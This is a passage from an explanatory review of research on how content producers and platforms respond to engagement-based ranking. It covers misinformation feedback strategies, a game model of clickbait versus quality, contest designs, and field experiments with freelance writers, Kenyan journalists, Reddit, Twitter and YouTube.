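| Engagement per story, all stories | 52% | 50% |

A platform that looked at total engagement would find the two types of producer almost equally popular. If it looked at individual stories, it might conclude that one audience liked truth and the other liked falsehood, even though all the simulated readers had the same preferences.

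This result is partly built into the definition of success, because Stewart and colleagues kept the strategies with the highest engagement per false story. Across all the random strategies, true stories did slightly better than false ones. The simulations therefore suggest that a producer who is good at spreading falsehood will probably make it look popular, but not that a producer who reacts to engagement in some arbitrary way will. The successful strategies are still the relevant ones if unsuccessful misinformation sites tend to give up.

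### When engagement matches preference

Stewart and colleagues next let the producer adjust his strategy too, paying close attention to his own payoff. They varied what the reader wanted and how much attention she paid to hers. The outcomes fall into six regions:

| Region | Producer promotes | Reader prefers | Attention to payoff | Stories that draw more engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | False stories | True | High | True |
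| F2 | False stories | True | Low to moderate | False |
| F3 | False stories | False | Any | False |
| T1 | True stories | False | High | False |
| T2 | True stories | False | Low to moderate | True |
| T3 | True stories | True | Any | True |

Engagement matches the reader's preference in four of the regions, but in F2 and T2 it matches the producer's. In T2, an accurate producer can get careless readers to engage more with the truth even though they prefer falsehoods, so the mechanism doesn't inherently favour falsehood.

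An observer who sees false stories drawing more engagement could be looking at F2, F3 or T1. If he knows that the producer promotes falsehood, he can rule out T1, but he still can't tell F2 from F3 using engagement data. He needs separate evidence of what readers want, which is why Stewart and colleagues also surveyed them.

The six regions also help separate feedback from other explanations. If readers engaged with false stories because they are novel, false stories should also do better at mainstream outlets. If readers were merely careless, true stories should do at least as well as false ones everywhere. With feedback, whether true or false stories do better depends on what the producer is trying to promote.

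### Microtargeting

The worked illustration has one producer reacting to one reader. Most producers have many readers, whose moods partly cancel out. Suppose the producer publishes the same stories to G readers who change moods independently, and reacts to their average engagement. Each reader then has only 1/G of the single reader's influence on what he publishes. False stories draw engagement at a rate of 0.5 + 0.19/G and true ones at 0.5 − 0.19/G. The gap narrows as readers are added. With two readers the rates are 60% and 40%, and with ten they are 52% and 48%.

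Stewart and colleagues find the same thing in their simulations. As the number of independent groups that a producer must serve with the same stories grows, the advantage of false stories shrinks to zero, while total engagement does not change. The effect therefore requires a moderate to high degree of microtargeting, which means being able to send readers different stories based on each reader's past behavior.

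The number of independent groups matters, not the number of people, because 100 readers who change their habits together behave like a single reader. For example, a political page whose followers all get excited before an election could use a feedback strategy without knowing anything about them individually.

A producer may also not need to target readers himself. In Stewart and colleagues' game, the "producer" can be a platform that promotes stories. If a feed shows a user more posts from doubtful sources whenever she has been engaging a lot, it is using a feedback strategy specific to her, even if each source publishes a fixed mixture of stories.

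### A belief that confirms itself

This can happen even if the producer doesn't want to spread falsehood. Suppose he wants only engagement but believes that readers like false stories, perhaps because he has read that false news is more novel. When engagement rises, he credits his false stories and publishes more of them. When he checks his figures, he finds that false stories have drawn more engagement than true ones, as he expected.

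In the worked illustration, he would see 69% for false stories and 31% for true ones, and conclude that readers prefer false stories by more than two to one. If he had tossed a coin each day to decide whether to publish a true or a false story, he would have seen no difference between the two.

Stewart and colleagues simulated producers of true and false stories whose readers preferred the truth. Producers who assumed that readers like falsehood got more engagement on false stories. Producers who assumed that readers like the truth got more engagement on true stories, as did those who assumed nothing and tried every kind of strategy. Engagement matched the mistaken belief only when readers paid little attention to either accuracy or payoff.

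The mistake can spread to other producers. If one outlet deliberately promotes falsehood with a feedback strategy, its public engagement figures suggest that false stories are popular. A competitor with no agenda might copy the outlet, even though it would get more engagement from the same readers by publishing true stories.

### Attentive readers

The mechanism breaks down easily when readers can recognise false stories. If the reader in the worked illustration checks one story in five and reacts correctly to what she finds, the gap almost closes, to 51% for false stories and 49% for true ones. If she checks three in ten, true stories lead by 57% to 43%. In the simulations, engagement with false stories falls toward zero as attention to accuracy rises.

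Remembering past stories helps readers less than attending closely to their payoff. Successful misinformation strategies still got more engagement for false stories when readers took the last round into account, and a longer memory made little difference. A reader without memory who attends closely to her payoff stops engaging with the misinformation producer at all, while one who also remembers the last round engages more with his true stories.

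When Stewart and colleagues increased how much readers lost by engaging with a false story, engagement with the producer fell close to zero. Feedback strategies should therefore work best when a false story does readers little harm, as with gossip about a politician, or when readers never trace the harm back to the story.

The game treats attention to accuracy as fixed, although people may check more when they have more reason to. In *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (Danenberg and Fudenberg, 2024), readers choose how closely to examine each story before deciding whether to share it, and closer examination takes more effort. Readers look more closely when false stories are common and plausible. If false stories become too common, readers stop looking and share nothing.

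A producer may therefore do better with less plausible stories. Suppose a false story has credibility c, the chance that it isn't obviously false at a glance, and that readers check it with probability 0.8c. (The 0.8 is invented.) The story gets past them with probability c(1 − 0.8c). This is 25% when c = 0.9 but 31% when c = 0.6, because readers check the less credible story less often. Danenberg and Fudenberg conclude that producers of false news may choose implausible stories even when plausible ones cost nothing extra. They also find that a platform may do better to check no stories than to check only a few, since checking a few makes readers trust unflagged stories more.

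If readers behaved this way toward a producer with a feedback strategy, they would check most carefully when he was publishing the most false stories, and his advantage would shrink. But Danenberg and Fudenberg assume that readers know the current share of true stories, on the grounds that the truth about earlier stories has come out and the mix isn't changing too quickly. A producer with a feedback strategy changes the mix on purpose, so readers who judge him by last month's stories may check less carefully when he is publishing more false ones.

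Readers may also have little reason to become more selective. In *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026), readers can make an effort to seek out high-quality items, which take producers more effort and are worth more to readers. Suppose there are 20 items, a reader has time for half of them, and a high-quality item is worth 1 more to her than a low-quality one. The most she can gain by being selective is 5. If she would need to gain 10 to make selecting worth the effort, she won't do it, and producers who make high-quality items get no reward for the extra work. Even when selecting takes little effort, a state in which no readers select and no producers make high-quality items is stable, because there is nothing good to find. The kind of inattention that Stewart and colleagues assume can therefore last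 even among sensible people.

### Producers without feedback

Without feedback, F2 and T2 disappear. If the producer publishes false stories at a constant rate and the reader never checks, she engages with true and false stories equally often. If she checks with probability a₀, her engagement rate is exactly a₀ higher for true stories. Engagement per story then shows which kind she prefers, though it may understate how strongly.

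This holds only because the game makes true and false stories equally attractive. In the model of honest and dishonest publishers, false headlines get more clicks than true ones on average even though nobody reacts to engagement, because dishonest publishers choose how appealing their headlines are. Hidden dishonest publishers create a difference between publishers, whose headlines are either all true or all false, while a feedback strategy creates a difference within one producer's output.

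The game doesn't show whether actual producers follow feedback strategies. To do so, they would need readers whose engagement varies, and they would need to see that engagement soon after publishing. They would also need some idea which of their stories are false, although the simulations allow them to get this wrong 30% of the time. The game leaves out the platform's ranking, so a story reaches the reader even if the last one got little engagement. On a platform that ranks by predicted engagement, fewer people may see the true stories that a producer publishes to win readers back after his engagement drops.

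### Competing sources

Competition can increase readers' engagement with misinformation, even though they can go elsewhere. Stewart and colleagues placed one misinformation producer among a growing number of mainstream ones, and the reader engaged more with his false stories as the number of alternatives grew. Each producer accounted for a smaller part of what she got from the news overall, so she had less reason to notice that one of them was serving her badly.

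That test kept every producer's strategy fixed. *How media competition fuels the spread of misinformation* (Amini, Bayiz and colleagues, 2025) models two opposing camps of news sources that adjust to each other as they compete for influence over the public. A false story attracts extra attention at once but moves the source's credibility a little toward 0, while a true story moves it a little toward 1. If the public gives a source's past credibility a weight of 0.9, one false story lowers a fully credible source to 0.9, and ten in a row lower it to about 0.35.

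Some readers in this model care about credibility and others hardly do, so a source can lose sceptical readers and still gain influence over the rest. Amini and colleagues find that each camp publishes more misinformation when the other does. However, they assume that false news attracts attention in its own right, which Stewart and colleagues deliberately leave out. The engagement that a false story receives in Amini and colleagues' model is therefore partly a sign of real interest, and competition gives producers more reason to exploit that interest.

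## What do producers make when they compete for engagement?

A producer who wants more views can make better work, use more tricks, or do both, as when a carefully researched video has a lurid thumbnail. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model this choice as a game between producers on a platform that ranks by engagement. The producers in the model want only views and make whatever attracts them at the lowest production cost, unlike producers of misinformation, who have an agenda.

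### The quality-and-gaming game

Each producer makes one item and decides how much quality and how much gaming to put into it, without knowing what the others are making. When a user arrives, the platform removes the items she would refuse and shows her the remaining item with the highest engagement score. A producer earns 1 if the platform shows his item and 0 otherwise, and he pays the cost of making it either way.

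In the linear version of the game:

user value = quality − gaming/t + a

engagement = quality + gaming

cost = quality + g × gaming

An item's value to the user is measured relative to the best other use of her time, so she accepts any item worth zero or more. Her tolerance for gaming is t, and an item made with no effort has value a to her. A unit of quality takes one unit of effort, and a unit of gaming takes a smaller amount, g. Immorlica and colleagues have Twitter in mind. Changing a few words makes a post more offensive, which gets people to repost it with comments. Checking its facts takes hours and gets people to repost it without comment. The platform counts both kinds of repost equally. Nearly the same equations describe the two-systems model, with span as quality and moreishness as gaming.

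Suppose t = 2, a = 1 and g = 0.1. Here are four items a producer could make:

| Item | Quality | Gaming | Engagement | Cost | User value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Gaming only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Both | 0.67 | 3.33 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

A producer can reach an engagement of 2 by quality alone, which costs him 2 and gives the user a utility of 3, or by gaming alone, which costs him 0.2 and gives her a utility of 0. A view is worth only 1 to him, so he would never choose the first option. Beyond a gaming level of 2, the user refuses the item unless the producer also adds half a unit of quality for every further unit of gaming.

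### How the producers settle

With two producers, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If they make identical items, each has an even chance of the view, and either could win it for certain by adding a little more gaming. Each keeps adding more than the other until an item costs 1 to make, at which point each loses 0.5 on average. One of them would then do better to make no effort, but the other could then win with almost none, and both would start adding more again.

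Immorlica and colleagues therefore look for a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which each producer picks his item at random according to certain odds. No producer could earn more on average by choosing differently while the others keep to their odds. This is a fair description of real producers as long as none of them can predict exactly what his rivals will publish, even if they don't choose at random.

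In the example, every item that a producer sometimes makes must earn him the same average profit, since otherwise he would drop the less profitable ones. An item made with no effort costs nothing and almost never wins, so its profit is zero, and every other item's average profit must be zero too. An item's chance of winning must therefore equal its cost, which means that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A fifth of items cost less than 0.2 and contain gaming but no quality. The rest have gaming between 2 and 3.33 and just enough quality to keep the user from refusing them.

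The user sees the more engaging of the two items. The averages below compare this rule with two others, ranking by quality alone and choosing at random among the items she would accept. Producers make different items under each rule.

| Platform chooses by | Quality seen | Gaming seen | Engagement | User value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.39 | 2.76 | 3.15 | 0.01 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
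| Chance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Ranking by quality is an ideal for comparison, because a platform can seldom observe quality directly.

### Why the best items are also gamed

Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users are alike and gaming has a cost, then of any two items producers make in equilibrium, the one with more gaming has at least as much quality. The result holds for general cost and value functions as well as linear ones. Because quality on its own is an expensive way to raise engagement, producers add only as much as they need to get users to put up with more gaming.

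When users differ in their tolerance for gaming, each producer aims an item at one group and supplies just enough quality for it. Quality and gaming still rise together among items aimed at the same group, but they may not across groups. For example, an item for very tolerant users may have a lot of gaming and little quality.

This makes engagement poor evidence of user value, even though it rises with quality. In the example, an item with an engagement of 1 leaves the user 0.5 better off, while any item with an engagement between 2 and 4 leaves her neither better nor worse off. A platform could be right that its most engaging items are the best made but wrong that users gain the most from them. Of the items she sees, 96% are worth no more to her than her alternatives.

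### Making gaming costlier

It would seem that a platform could improve quality by making tricks harder to use. In the linear game with identical users, Immorlica and colleagues prove the opposite: the average quality that users see falls as g rises, for any number of producers. The example shows the size of the effect:

| Cost of gaming (g) | Quality seen | Gaming seen | User value |
|---|---|---|---|
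| 0 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 2.76 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.93 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

In all four rows the two producers together spend 1 on average, the whole value of the view they are competing for. The more of this they spend on gaming, the less is left for quality. At g = 0.5, a gaming level of 2 would use up everything a producer could win, so nobody reaches the point where he needs quality to keep the user. (The theorem states a strict decline for every g below 1, but in this example quality has nowhere left to fall after 0.5.)

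Immorlica and colleagues encourage platforms to keep publishing their ranking algorithms, because producers then don't have to spend effort working out how to game them, and the quality that users see may improve.

The last column of the table gives a reason to be cautious about this advice. As gaming gets harder, the user sees less quality but is better off, because she also sees much less gaming. When gaming takes no effort, she sees as much quality as she would if the platform ranked by quality, but gets none of the benefit. So the argument for making gaming easy is reasonable for someone who cares about quality for its own sake, such as a regulator who wants the public to read well-researched news, but in this example it fails for someone who cares about user value.

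When users differ, quality can also fall even if gaming takes producers no effort. Immorlica and colleagues construct such cases with N groups of users, in which the average quality users see is at most 1/N, compared with two-thirds when content is ranked by quality.

### How ranking by engagement can lose engagement

For a fixed set of items, ranking by engagement gets the most engagement, by definition. But producers change what they make in response to the ranking, and ranking by engagement can lead them to make a set of items so poor that ranking by quality would have got more engagement.

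This happens only if users differ. Suppose gaming is free and a = 1. Half the users have a tolerance close to zero and refuse anything gamed. The other half have a tolerance of 0.5. Only clean items can win the first group, but they usually lose the second group to gamed items with higher scores. Each of the two producers therefore makes a clean item half the time and a gamed item the other half. Since neither kind reliably wins all the users, neither is worth much investment. Clean items have a quality of at most 0.5, and gamed items at most 0.25.

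Average engagement is 0.41. A quarter of the time, both producers make gamed items, and the intolerant half of the audience accepts neither. If the platform ranked by quality instead, the better item would attract every user, so producers would invest to win the whole audience and average engagement would be 0.67.

Immorlica and colleagues prove the result for two producers, free gaming and many groups with well-spaced tolerances, and their numerical estimates suggest that it holds for two or more groups. The tolerances also have to be fairly low, because very tolerant users would accept so much gaming that engagement would be high even with no quality. If all users are alike, ranking by engagement always gets at least as much engagement as ranking by quality, as in the earlier example (3.15 against 0.67). A platform that wants nothing but engagement therefore has a reason to reward quality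 only if its users differ enough in how much gaming they will tolerate.

### Worse than choosing at random

If all users are alike and a is above zero, users in the linear game are always worse off when the platform ranks by engagement than when it chooses at random. Under random choice, a producer can't improve his chances by adding anything to an item that users already accept, so he puts in no effort and the item is worth a to users. When the platform ranks by engagement, producers compete by adding gaming until they have used up nearly all of that value.

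The result depends heavily on a. When a = 1, users like even content that producers put no effort into, which may be true of friends' holiday photographs but is much less likely for investigative journalism. If a is zero or negative, random choice and ranking by engagement both give users no benefit, so neither is better. When users differ, either rule can be better. In the version based on the two-systems model, Immorlica and colleagues find cases with two types of user where ranking by engagement is better for users. These cases require the two types to be fairly similar.

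The game understates the harm that ranking by engagement can do to users. It assumes that the user can judge quality and gaming before she consumes an item, so she never ends up worse off than if she had closed the app. But someone who discovers only after clicking that a headline was misleading can end up worse off, so with partial attention, user value under ranking by engagement could fall below zero.

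### The evidence from Twitter

Immorlica and colleagues also looked for the predicted link between quality and gaming in real posts. They used an existing survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who had rated the top tweets in their personalised feed and in a chronological one. They measured gaming by how angry the reader thought the tweet's author was, on a scale from 0 to 4, and quality by the tweet's number of favourites (likes).

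The rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, were these:

| Tweets | Engagement-ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.131 | 0.086 |
| Political | 0.092 | 0.138 |
| Not political | 0.048 | 0.004 |

All of them are positive but small, and all but the last are statistically distinguishable from zero. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that they may be small because different respondents use the anger scale differently.

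The main difficulty is that favourites are a form of engagement, and in the model gaming raises engagement directly. If anger makes people tap the heart, angry tweets will have more favourites even when no author has put extra work into them, and the correlation will look the same. A convincing test would need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on how readers react, such as the accuracy of a tweet's claims.

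Other details weaken the case. In the engagement-ranked feed, the correlation is higher for all tweets together than for political or non-political tweets separately, so some of the correlation probably comes from political tweets being both angrier and more popular. Immorlica and colleagues also report positive correlations for many other emotions, including pleasant ones that they would not count as gaming, so perhaps emotional tweets simply get more favourites. The data are compatible with the theorem, but also with many other explanations.

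### What a platform can promise producers

The platform in this game always shows the item with the highest score. Several later models let it promise exposure on other terms, in order to find which promise gets the best work from producers. A platform may be tempted to break such a promise once the items exist. Suppose it has promised to rank by quality and no producer is gaming engagement. If one producer starts gaming, his item may well have the highest engagement of those available, and the platform must refuse to show it or the other producers will start gaming too.

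*Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) studies a platform that decides in advance how much exposure to give the best item, the second best and so on. If the platform wants users to see the highest quality, it should give all the exposure to the winner. If it cares about the average quality of everything producers make, and each step up in quality costs more than the one before, it should share exposure equally among all but the last producer. For a mixture of these aims, the best rule gives the last producer nothing and the others equal shares, except that the winner's share may be larger.

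Winner-takes-all can be much better for users. With three producers whose costs are proportional to quality, users see an average quality of 0.6 if the winner takes all and 0.4 if the top two share. The average quality of what the producers make is one third in both cases.

In other models, the platform can charge or pay producers. In *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025) let the platform charge producers an entry fee and add the proceeds to the rewards. They show that this can raise quality, partly by discouraging people who would have put in very little effort. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) examines what early exposure and payments a platform should offer newcomers so that they invest before they have an audience.

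In *Content Creation with Spillovers*, Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026) model producers who use AI tools that draw on each other's work, so that one producer's effort improves everyone's output. They show that producers may have no stable set of fixed choices if the platform gives all the attention to the best producer or divides it in proportion to quality. They propose setting a maximum share of attention for each producer and awarding a fraction of it equal to the producer's measured quality, regardless of what rivals do. There is then always a stable outcome that every producer likes at least as much as any other stable outcome. The platform must, however, withhold some attention from producers whose work falls short, for instance by showing filler.

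*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a platform that is funded by advertising and has the widest choice of promises. The platform decides who sees which items and how many advertisements go with them. It does best by sometimes showing people items that aren't worth their attention, because the extra audience motivates a producer to do better work for those who do like his subject. Producers below a certain ability get no audience, while those just above that level get a substantial one. A view on such a platform is weak evidence that the viewer wanted the item, since the platform may have shown it to her to motivate the producer.

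### When the score counts as user value

Most of these models are more optimistic than the quality-and-gaming game, mainly because of what they assume about the score. *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) defines a user's engagement as the match between an item and her interests, and uses that engagement as her utility. Total user utility and total producer utility are therefore equal by construction. Each producer specialises in a single feature of content, and in the paper's experiments users and producers both gain when the platform more reliably shows each user her best match.

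Suppose a user's interests are 70% gardening and 30% football, with one producer for each. If the platform chooses fairly randomly and shows her gardening 60% of the time, her utility is 0.54. If it shows her gardening 98% of the time, her utility is 0.69. This reasoning holds within the model, but producers there can raise engagement only by pleasing her more, so relying more on engagement could hardly harm her.

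Other papers build the assumption into their definition of quality. Zhu and colleagues interpret quality as the probability that a user engages with an item once she sees it. Ohayon and colleagues allow it to be either predicted satisfaction or predicted engagement, and add it up to get social welfare. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* goes furthest, because it counts a click-through as a success and includes skill with thumbnails and titles in quality, so a misleading thumbnail would count as an investment in quality.

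Golrezaei and colleagues assume that the platform can rank by quality, and they measure user welfare by the quality of what users see. Chen and colleagues also assume that the platform observes quality, arguing that real platforms run quick experiments on random viewers and infer an item's performance from engagement data. Viewers can still do badly in their model. If the platform knew exactly how much each viewer valued quality, it would bring about the same content as a planner who cared only about viewers, but it would show enough advertisements to cancel out all of their gain. When it doesn't know this, it can't turn all of that gain into advertising revenue, and its choices differ from the planner's.

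The linear example shows how much depends on the score. Return to t = 2, a = 1, g = 0.1 and two producers, and let the platform promise a certain share of exposure to the top item and the remainder to the other. User value is then:

| Share for the top item | Ranked by quality | Ranked by engagement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.67 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 1.29 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Users do best under winner-takes-all if the platform ranks by quality, as Golrezaei and colleagues say, but it is the worst of the three rules for them if the platform ranks by engagement. In that case, the less the contest matters, the better off users are. An analyst who took engagement for user value would miss this and credit users with a gain of 3.15 under winner-takes-all, when the true gain is 0.01.

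Other reward schemes have the same problem. Doubling the reward for a view, which is roughly what paying out entry fees is meant to achieve, more than doubles the average quality the user sees. But producers also do more gaming, and her gain drops from about 0.013 to 0.003. The rule that rewards each producer for his own score regardless of rivals does no better. If a producer earned 0.3 for each unit of engagement, his most profitable item would have a gaming level of 2 and no quality at all. These calculations don't contradict the theorems in the later models, which don't cover gaming. But a platform can't apply those theorems to an engagement score without first checking that producers can't easily game it.

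A few models distinguish the score from the value users get. In *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025), the platform estimates users' preferences from noisy behavioural data and matches items to that estimate, but users benefit according to their true preferences. The score and user value differ in this model because of estimation errors, not because of tricks by producers.

In Chujyo and colleagues' model, viewers can choose to be selective, while the platform makes no promises and pays producers the same for every view, whatever the item's quality. High-quality work can still survive. In one setting, 100 viewers have time for half of 20 items, a high-quality item adds 3 more to a viewer's payoff than a low-quality one, and being selective reduces that payoff by 2. This setting has a stable state in which 93% of producers make high-quality items, although only about 4% of viewers are selective.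 The other viewers benefit from the selective viewers' efforts. But if being selective reduced a viewer's payoff by more than 15, high-quality items would disappear however much producers earned per view.

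## How have producers responded when the rewarded signal changed?

When a platform changes the signal it rewards, users see different content almost at once, even if producers keep making the same posts. Suppose 20 of 100 posts are angry and each post gets 1,000 views. If the platform starts to favour comments, and views of the angry posts triple while views of the others stay the same, the angry posts' share of all views rises from 20% to 43%. Someone who studied only what users see might mistake this change in the platform's selection for a change in what producers post.

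The models of competing producers predict that producers will also adapt by changing what they make. To test that prediction, a researcher has to examine everything producers make, including what nobody sees, and compare producers who face different rewards for reasons unrelated to their work. Experiments that assign rewards at random do this best. The changes to rewards at YouTube and Facebook are much harder to interpret because every producer faced the new reward at the same time.

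### Writers paid to inform or to attract attention

The cleanest evidence of adaptation comes from Serra-Garcia (2026), in *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*. She hired 149 freelance writers, most of whom had experience of writing to attract attention, to summarise recent research on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate. Each received a page or two about each of four research articles and wrote a headline and three sentences on each, for 595 summaries in all. The usual fee was $20. A writer could also earn a $5 tip, under one of three rules that Serra-Garcia assigned at random:

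- **Inform:** a reader answers questions about the research correctly.
- **Attract clicks:** a reader chooses to read more about the research.
- **Go viral:** a reader thinks this summary would be shared more than the others.

*The Attention–Information Tradeoff* (Serra-Garcia, 2025), a manuscript version of the same study, details how the texts changed. Coders who didn't know which tip a writer was working for split each summary into pieces of information and checked them against the source material. Summaries written to inform had 4.3 accurate pieces on average. Those written for clicks had about 0.6 fewer, and those written to go viral about 0.8 fewer. These writers filled the space with things that weren't in the source material, often remarks about why the topic matters to the reader. They did not make more errors, as summaries had between 0.35 and 0.39 wrong or incomplete statements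 on average under all three rules.

The summaries written for clicks or to go viral mainly left out detail about how the research was done. Of the summaries written to inform, 48% mentioned whom or what the researchers had studied, compared with 39% of those written for clicks and 34% of those written to go viral. Exclamation marks appeared in 5% of the summaries written to inform and about 28% of the others. Direct appeals to the reader, such as a promise of better sleep, appeared in 15% of the summaries written to inform, 32% of those written for clicks and 41% of those written to go viral.

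Selection can't explain these differences, because Serra-Garcia analysed every summary, whether or not anyone clicked on it. The writers also had no feedback, since they handed in their work before they could see what drew clicks. A small tip was enough to make them use what they already believed about readers.

Those beliefs were roughly right. Readers shown a list of eight summaries clicked on 20% of those written to inform, 25% of those written for clicks and 24% of those written to go viral, although the increase for viral summaries appeared in only one of two experiments. Readers who saw only the summary learned less from the attention-seeking ones. They answered 57% of questions correctly after a summary written to inform, and 5.5 percentage points fewer after one written for clicks.

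Clicking made up for some of the knowledge lost to clickbait summaries, because readers who clicked saw the full source material and then answered about 82% of questions correctly. Among 100 readers of an informative summary, 20 click, and the average score across all 100 is 62%. With the clickbait version, 25 click, but the other 75 score only 51.5%, so the average is about 59%. This difference is close to the 2.8-point drop that Serra-Garcia measured, which was only marginally significant.

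A platform that compared click rates would conclude that readers preferred the clickbait version. Some of the extra clicks did help readers, but some of the information they clicked to find would have been in the summary if the writer had been paid to inform. Readers who didn't click also had a somewhat exaggerated idea of the findings. They were more inclined to think that doctors officially recommend, for example, a particular diet for insomnia, when the research offered only early evidence for it.

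The writers had no reputation to protect, and knowing they were in a study may have made them more careful about accuracy. Still, their headlines resembled real ones about the same articles. About 44% of the content in the attention-seeking headlines was taken accurately from the source, compared with 31% in tweets, 50% in blogs and 60% in news reports.

### Journalists paid by the click

A larger reward over a longer period had stronger effects. Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues (*Incentivizing Engagement*, 2025) worked with a Kenyan news site that bought articles from freelance writers, who chose their own subjects. For five months from September 2017, the site kept paying 72 writers 100 shillings (about a dollar) per published article and paid 74 others, chosen at random, by views. In the second group, an article earned nothing if it had fewer than 400 views, 100 shillings if it had 800,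 and about 150 if it had 5,000.

Writers paid by the click drew 107% more views per day than the other writers, and at least three times as many views per article. They spent a quarter more time on each article but published 74% fewer, and their total earnings fell by about half. Writers who disliked risk cut back the most, which makes sense because more than a quarter of articles could be expected to earn nothing.

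Their subjects and tone changed too. The share of articles about politics rose by 33 percentage points from a base of 35%, and the share about national rather than local news rose by 19 points. Headlines had 17% fewer positive words, and the tone of the articles was 58% more negative. Editors who didn't know which writers were on which contract rated the articles from 1 to 5 for accuracy, depth, impartiality and style, and these ratings hardly changed. The extra effort therefore increased engagement but had little effect on quality as the editors judged it.

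Paying writers by the click seems to have reduced the number of political articles each writer published, even though politics made up a larger share of their output. The share rose because writers almost stopped covering other subjects. Over 100 days, a writer on the old contract published about 62 articles, roughly 22 political and 40 non-political. A writer paid by the click published about 16, roughly 11 political and 5 non-political. These figures are approximate because they combine averages.

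This is still adaptation, since the writers decided what to drop. The site's readers got less local news as a result, rather than many new political stories. Some of the rise in views per article must also have come from writers skipping articles that few people would have read.

Two features of the setting probably enlarged the effect. Kenya held a presidential election in August 2017 and repeated it in October, so political stories were unusually popular. The gap in views was widest in the first three months. The writers on the old contract also moved away from politics during the experiment. Balbuzanov and colleagues suggest this happened because the writers paid by the click got to the big political stories first, and editors often rejected duplicates.

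The writers did all this without being able to predict how many views their articles would get. They had to guess the number when they submitted each article, and those paid by the click guessed no more accurately than the others. Political subjects, national stories and a more hostile tone were all associated with more views, but had little relation to the number of views writers expected. So producers can move toward what draws engagement even if they poorly understand why it does.

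A third group of 71 writers could choose their contract. Only 31% chose to be paid by the click, and the group as a whole drew no more views per day than writers on the old contract. Producers may adapt much less when engagement pay is optional than when a platform imposes it.

### Attention without pay

Most people who post on social media earn nothing from it, so they might care less about engagement. In *Paying Attention*, Srinivasan (2023) tested this on Reddit, a network of discussion forums where people mostly post under invented names and earn no money from popular posts. He used over a thousand automated accounts to add friendly, machine-written comments to randomly chosen posts, then tracked what about 90,000 users posted next.

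Users who received three extra comments posted about 15% more over the following week. Six extra comments had no effect on average. Other users seem to have found six suspicious, since they downvoted the comments more often and were 61% more likely to accuse the commenters of being bots. When Srinivasan separated well-received comments from badly received ones, the well-received ones were associated with more posting. However, he made that comparison after seeing the results, and whether a comment was well received was not randomly assigned.

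More attention had larger effects. Srinivasan also used records of two billion Reddit posts to compare users whose posts had just become popular with users who had just published an ordinary post. After a first success, users posted 183% more per day for a month. In a smaller sample from TikTok, the increase was 190%. Most of the effect came from the first few signs of approval, and a post with 21 upvotes (Reddit's version of likes) raised later output about as much as one with over 500. Output jumped the day after the success and then slowly declined, which fits a reaction to the success better than the possibility that people who are about to become more active are also more likely to have a hit.

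*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) analysed an experiment with 4.9 million Twitter users. For two weeks, Twitter showed posts from a randomly chosen group more often and more prominently. Those users got more engagement and responded by posting more and spending more time on the site. Each additional like, reply or repost led to an average of only 8.4 extra seconds on the site over two weeks, but more than two minutes among the most responsive 1% of users. The strongest responders tended to have many connections and old accounts, but they used the site less regularly than others.

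Neither study shows that people changed the kind of thing they posted. On Reddit, the average score of their posts stayed about the same after a success. But these results suggest that attention can change the mix of content on a platform by changing how much each person posts, which is different from individuals adapting what they make or the ranking alone selecting what is shown. If a platform begins to favour quizzes, people who already make them get more attention and post more, while people who make other things get less attention and may post less. A month later there are more quizzes to choose from, although no one has switched to making them.

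The effect on a whole platform is hard to estimate from such experiments. Mummalaneni and colleagues point out that if Twitter had boosted everyone equally, the order of posts would not have changed. Attention given to one producer comes largely from others, so counting only what the boosted producers do will overstate the total gain in content.

### YouTube's change from clicks to viewing time

Until about 2012, YouTube relied heavily on clicks to decide which videos to recommend. This rewarded producers for misleading titles and thumbnails, because a viewer who left after ten seconds counted as much as one who stayed to the end. The company then made viewing time its main target. Clicks fell at first, but over time more users kept coming back.

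YouTube's switch to rewarding viewing time is one of the best-known cases of a platform improving its content by choosing a better signal. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe two explanations for the change, which may both be true. The first is that viewing time is a better sign that people found a video worth watching, and the second is that it translates more directly into advertising, which YouTube was trying to make money from at the time. The rise in retention favours the first explanation but doesn't exclude the second, since a company can earn more from viewers who are also better off.

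It is less clear how much producers contributed to the rise in retention. The new ranking could have raised retention on its first day by moving misleading videos down, with no change in what anyone uploaded. But misleading thumbnails lost most of their value if viewers left quickly, so some producers presumably gave them up or made videos that lived up to them. Producers also had more reason to make longer videos. If viewers watch all of a three-minute video but only half of a ten-minute one, the longer video gets five minutes of viewing time and the shorter one three, even if the shorter one explains the same thing better.

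Measuring how much of the improvement came from producers would require comparing uploads from before and after the change, including videos that YouTube hardly recommended. Even that would be difficult, because cameras, connections and audiences were also changing quickly in those years. The case therefore shows that changing the signal can help users, but it is weak evidence about adaptation. It also did not settle whether people value what they watch longest, which Gamba and colleagues describe as still in dispute.

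### Facebook's points for comments and shares

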